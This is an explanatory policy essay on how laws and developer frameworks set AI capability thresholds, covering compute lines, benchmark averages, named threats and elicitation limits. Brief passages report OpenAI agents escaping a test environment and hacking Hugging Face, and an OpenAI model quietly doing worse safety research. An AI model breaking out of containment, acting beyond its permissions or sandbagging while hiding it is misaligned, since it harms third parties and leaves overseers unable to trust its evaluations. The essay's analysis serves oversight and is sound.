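Laws and company policies use thresholds to decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, some on general capability, and some on a model's ability to do particular dangerous things. Only a general-capability threshold needs a scale that covers everything a model can do. Someone worried about one threat can test for it directly, without deciding how much it should count compared with skill at chess or contract law.

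### Why an average can flag the wrong system

Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted tasks, and one of them is dangerous, such as breaking into the control system of a power grid. A generalist AI averages 0.70 across all the tasks but scores 0.05 on the dangerous task. A specialist AI averages 0.50 but scores 0.60 on that task.

| System | Average | Dangerous task | Limit of 0.60 on the average | Limit of 0.30 on the dangerous task |
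|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.70 | 0.05 | Exceeds it | Stays below |
| Specialist | 0.50 | 0.60 | Stays below | Exceeds it |

The limit on the average flags the wrong system. Lowering it doesn't help much, because any limit low enough to flag the specialist also flags the generalist. The dangerous task has a weight of only 1%, so if the specialist went from always failing it to always succeeding, its average would rise by only 0.01. To put the specialist ahead, we would have to raise that weight to more than 27%, and the test would no longer be very general.

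Real models rarely differ this much, since their scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together. But even with a strong correlation, a general measure can miss many of the models that are best at a dangerous task. Two benchmarks in the same category typically correlate at about 0.8. Suppose general capability correlates that strongly with ability at the dangerous task, and scores follow a bell curve. A regulator who flags the top tenth of models by general capability would then miss about 44% of the top tenth at the dangerous task. To catch 90% of that top tenth, the regulator would have to flag the top 29% of all models by general capability. A general measure would therefore be a poor final test, though it could be useful as a first screen.

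### Thresholds based on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) × the number of training tokens, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

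This measure needs no test tasks. *Recital 112* (on Mishcon de Reya's site), one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, points out that developers have to allocate compute before training starts. So before there is a model to test, they can tell a regulator that it will cross the threshold.

*Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these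 laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's compute threshold is also easier to change. The Commission must amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and can designate a model below it. California legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they excluded models below the compute threshold and removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust part of the law by regulation.

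### Which operations count

Someone has to decide which operations count as part of a model's training. The Commission's guidelines generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they make several exceptions.

| Counts toward the EU's line | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produces), even samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
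| Training earlier models whose weights become part of the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Exploratory research and failed data experiments |

The exception for parent models could matter a great deal because distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, often transfers much of the stronger model's ability with relatively little compute. Suppose a parent takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer spends 2 × 10²⁴ operations generating answers from it and 6 × 10²⁴ training a smaller model on them. Excluding the parent's training, the smaller model's total is 8 × 10²⁴, so it stays below the threshold even if it is nearly as capable as the parent.

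The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can perform low-precision operations faster, so a developer who uses such operations can reach the threshold sooner on the same hardware. Counting all operations equally is simple, but it is still a weighting. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

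Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. A much smaller amount of specialized training might teach a model one dangerous skill.

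California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The wording makes it less clear whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts. Two laws with the same compute threshold could therefore classify the same model differently.

### Claude models below the American line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 requires, most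 of the Claude models it released that year are not "frontier models" under California law.

This doesn't put Anthropic outside SB 53, which applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. A reply to backslashN's post points out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish also didn't say how many models fell below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's.

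The statement is better evidence that compute has become a poor guide to ability. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. Developers would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data, but a limit on single runs wouldn't cover most of that compute.

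Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American compute threshold to 10²⁵. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, this change would make up for about two years of progress. The threshold would still not be equally strict for everyone. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, which would let it reach a higher level of ability before crossing any given threshold. McCandlish accepts that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

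OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish also blames this gap on the law's relying only on the 10²⁶ compute line. But lowering the line might not have been enough, because the law as enacted also defines which incidents developers have to report, and its loss-of-control category covers only those that cause death or bodily injury.

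Compute can also be measured across a whole company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies disclose the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable, and that an outside auditor check the figures. In one of their illustrations, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. A company-wide measure would cover the experiments that a limit on single runs misses.

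It would also require companies to choose how to convert different chips into a common unit and which research counts as improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that such research is hard to define crisply, but they think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. Their measure is better suited to controlling the speed of development than to deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, since a company that reduced its research to 20% of its compute might already have a dangerous model.

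### General capability in the EU's law

The AI Act uses compute as a stand-in for capability. Its *Recital 111* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The recital calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" and says that benchmarks should supplement it, and that thresholds and benchmarks should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

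This definition compares models with one another instead of with a fixed level of danger. If the best models improve, an older model may no longer match them, although it can do as much harm as before. The most advanced model would meet the definition even if every model were harmless.

The comparison also depends on how the environments are weighted. If system Y from the earlier example were the most advanced model, X could match it under some weightings but not others. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations may argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission must decide whether to accept that argument. When the evidence is mixed, the choice of benchmarks could determine the Commission's decision.

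The European Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate models below the compute line. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, and the kinds of input and output. Most of these describe what went into a model or what form its output takes. Point (e) is closer to general capability. It covers benchmarks, the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. The Commission notes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models that underlie AI agents.

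The annex contains no formula for combining these criteria, so the Commission has to weigh them case by case. Even counting tasks requires judgment, since translating French and translating German could count as one task or two. But one advantage of this discretion is that the Commission could designate the specialist in the earlier example for its unusual combination of autonomy and tools, without first showing that its average score is high.

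The Commission faces a similar problem when it decides whether a model is general-purpose. Under its guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't list tasks that such a model must be able to do, as Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* explains. The Commission chose compute partly because it is "straightforward for providers to estimate", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

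The 10²³ figure is meant to correspond to models with about a billion parameters, which the Act treats as a sign of generality. But larger models don't always take more compute to train. Among the eight models in the guidelines' annex, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 1 billion took almost nine times as many. The guidelines therefore allow exceptions: a model above the threshold might not qualify if it lacks significant generality, and one below it may qualify if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Applying these exceptions still requires someone to judge how general a model is, without an official list of tasks to judge it by.

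### Thresholds for named threats

A threshold for a named threat starts from a way AI could cause serious harm and specifies how much ability would be too much. SB 53 combines this approach with a compute threshold, which determines which models the law covers. The "catastrophic risk" that developers must assess involves particular threats, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

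The large developers' own policies also use named threats. Their 2025 versions illustrate how the definitions work:

- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level for weapons if it gave people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
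- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** had a threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** called its thresholds "critical capability levels". They covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and several of them depended on how much harm a model could add.

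None of these definitions requires an overall score. Writing superb poetry brings a model no closer to any of the thresholds, and a narrow model that can design a pathogen can cross one even if it fails at almost everything else. Developers can also match safeguards to a specific threat, for example by blocking certain biology questions, but they couldn't work out what to block from a high average score.

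However, these definitions leave several choices open, including what to compare the model with. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with the tools that are public today, and a 5% chance with a new model. Success is five times as likely with the new model as with the 2021 tools, but only 1.25 times as likely as with today's tools. Choosing this baseline poses the same difficulty as choosing a default for Yudkowsky's measure. Using today's tools as the baseline shows what the new model adds, but a series of models that each add a little could then raise the risk a lot without any of them crossing the threshold.

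Developers also have to choose tasks to represent each threat. They can't test every threat directly, for example by asking novices to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems, trials in which people plan with and without a model's help, and hacking exercises on simulated networks. These can overstate or understate the danger. A model might answer the questions well but be little help to a person with poor laboratory skills. It might also fail a hacking exercise because it misunderstood the rules, but still be able to break into a real company.

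One way to combine results from several test tasks is to flag a model that exceeds the cut-off on any of them. Unlike an average, this rule uses no weights, and listing the same task twice doesn't change the result. It resembles the worst-case scores discussed earlier, except that here a high score is the bad outcome. The drawback is false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, at least one will do so 64% of the time. Requiring a model to exceed the cut-off on two tasks would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss a model that is dangerous in only one way.

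Measurement can show what a model does, but the cut-off depends on how much danger people are willing to accept. A 30% success rate might be tolerable for writing convincing spam but far too high for designing a pandemic virus. People also have to decide which safeguards are worth their drawbacks.

Companies now make many of these choices. Under SB 53, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), frontier companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The California Governor's recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would move more of the choices to the state, which would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap another named threat, recursive self-improvement,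 in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The state would need to decide how much human input keeps a project below the cap.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with different instructions, tools or resources. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. It can involve rewriting the instructions, providing software tools, allowing more time to reason, or training the model further on similar tasks.

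If a model fails all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts would narrow this range, but only for the set-up tested. For example, a thousand failures without internet access would be weak evidence of how the model would do with it.

The number of attempts also affects the danger. The generalist in the earlier example succeeds at the dangerous task only 5% of the time, well below the 0.30 limit, but an attacker may be able to try again.

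| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The generalist has just over a 30% chance of succeeding within seven attempts, so it exceeds the limit if the attacker gets that many. Whether the extra attempts should count depends on the threat. An attacker can often keep trying passwords or software flaws with little effort, but may get only one chance to release a pathogen. The limit therefore has to specify a number of attempts, just as a ranking of systems has to specify an amount of computation.

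A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The usual elicitation methods may not help if a model is holding back, because a better tool helps only if the model tries to use it. Evaluators can look for suspicious differences between similar tasks, or train the model briefly on successful examples and see whether its score jumps, but finding no hidden ability doesn't prove that there is none.

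People may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, as *Recital 111* acknowledges. Customers will try many more tools and instructions than any test team could, which can reveal new abilities. Improvements in the surrounding software can also make an old model more dangerous without any change to its weights.

Since a pass and a fail carry different amounts of information, it makes sense to set a warning threshold below the level of real concern. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework did this with "alert thresholds", meant to warn the company before a model reached a critical level. Anthropic followed similar logic with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold, but it added the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule this out.

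Developers also have to judge how large the margin should be. Setting the alarm very low will require safeguards for many models that don't need them. Setting it high means relying on testers to have found nearly everything a determined attacker would find. A general measure can't remove this problem, because benchmark scores are also lower bounds. But developers usually work hard to get high benchmark scores, so those scores may be closer to the model's real limit than its scores on dangerous tasks are.

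### Threats nobody has listed

The best argument for keeping a general measure is that a list of threats can't include one nobody has thought of. If a new kind of harm requires abilities that improve along with most others, a jump in general capability would give some warning, even if every test for the listed threats looked reassuring. Pachocki's case for perplexity limits rests partly on the same worry.

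How much warning a general measure gives depends on whether one underlying ability drives most test scores, which is still disputed. If it does, it will probably drive many dangers that nobody has listed too. If not, abilities that customers don't want could develop separately. A specialist system trained in secret for one purpose could also have a low general score, so a general measure is a weak defense against deliberate misuse of this kind.

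In 机器之心's summary, Kaplan gives a practical argument for including a broad capability index. A developer can easily make a model's pretraining loss look worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make the model look worse on a broad index, the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily. A developer could still lower the score by neglecting the few tested abilities that customers don't care about.

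One sensible approach is to use the general measure to decide when to run the detailed tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy did roughly this, with a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) as one trigger for a full assessment. The EU's compute threshold has a similar role, since it creates a presumption that a developer can challenge with evidence about the actual model.

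Mistakes in the weighting matter less for a trigger than for a final verdict, because the trigger can be set early. If two reasonable sets of benchmarks gave ECI scores that differed by 5 points, setting the trigger 5 points lower would bring the detailed tests forward by only about four months at the recent rate of progress. This would lead to some unnecessary testing, which is much easier to accept than unnecessary limits on development. A time horizon could work the same way, as long as the trigger was well within the range the tasks can measure.

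Regulators would also need to apply the trigger before release. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. If the index's units are similar to the ECI's, the gap is about six months of progress. A company can use an internal model for its own research long before customers see it, so a check at release would come too late for threats such as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could test internal models while there was still time to change how the company uses them.
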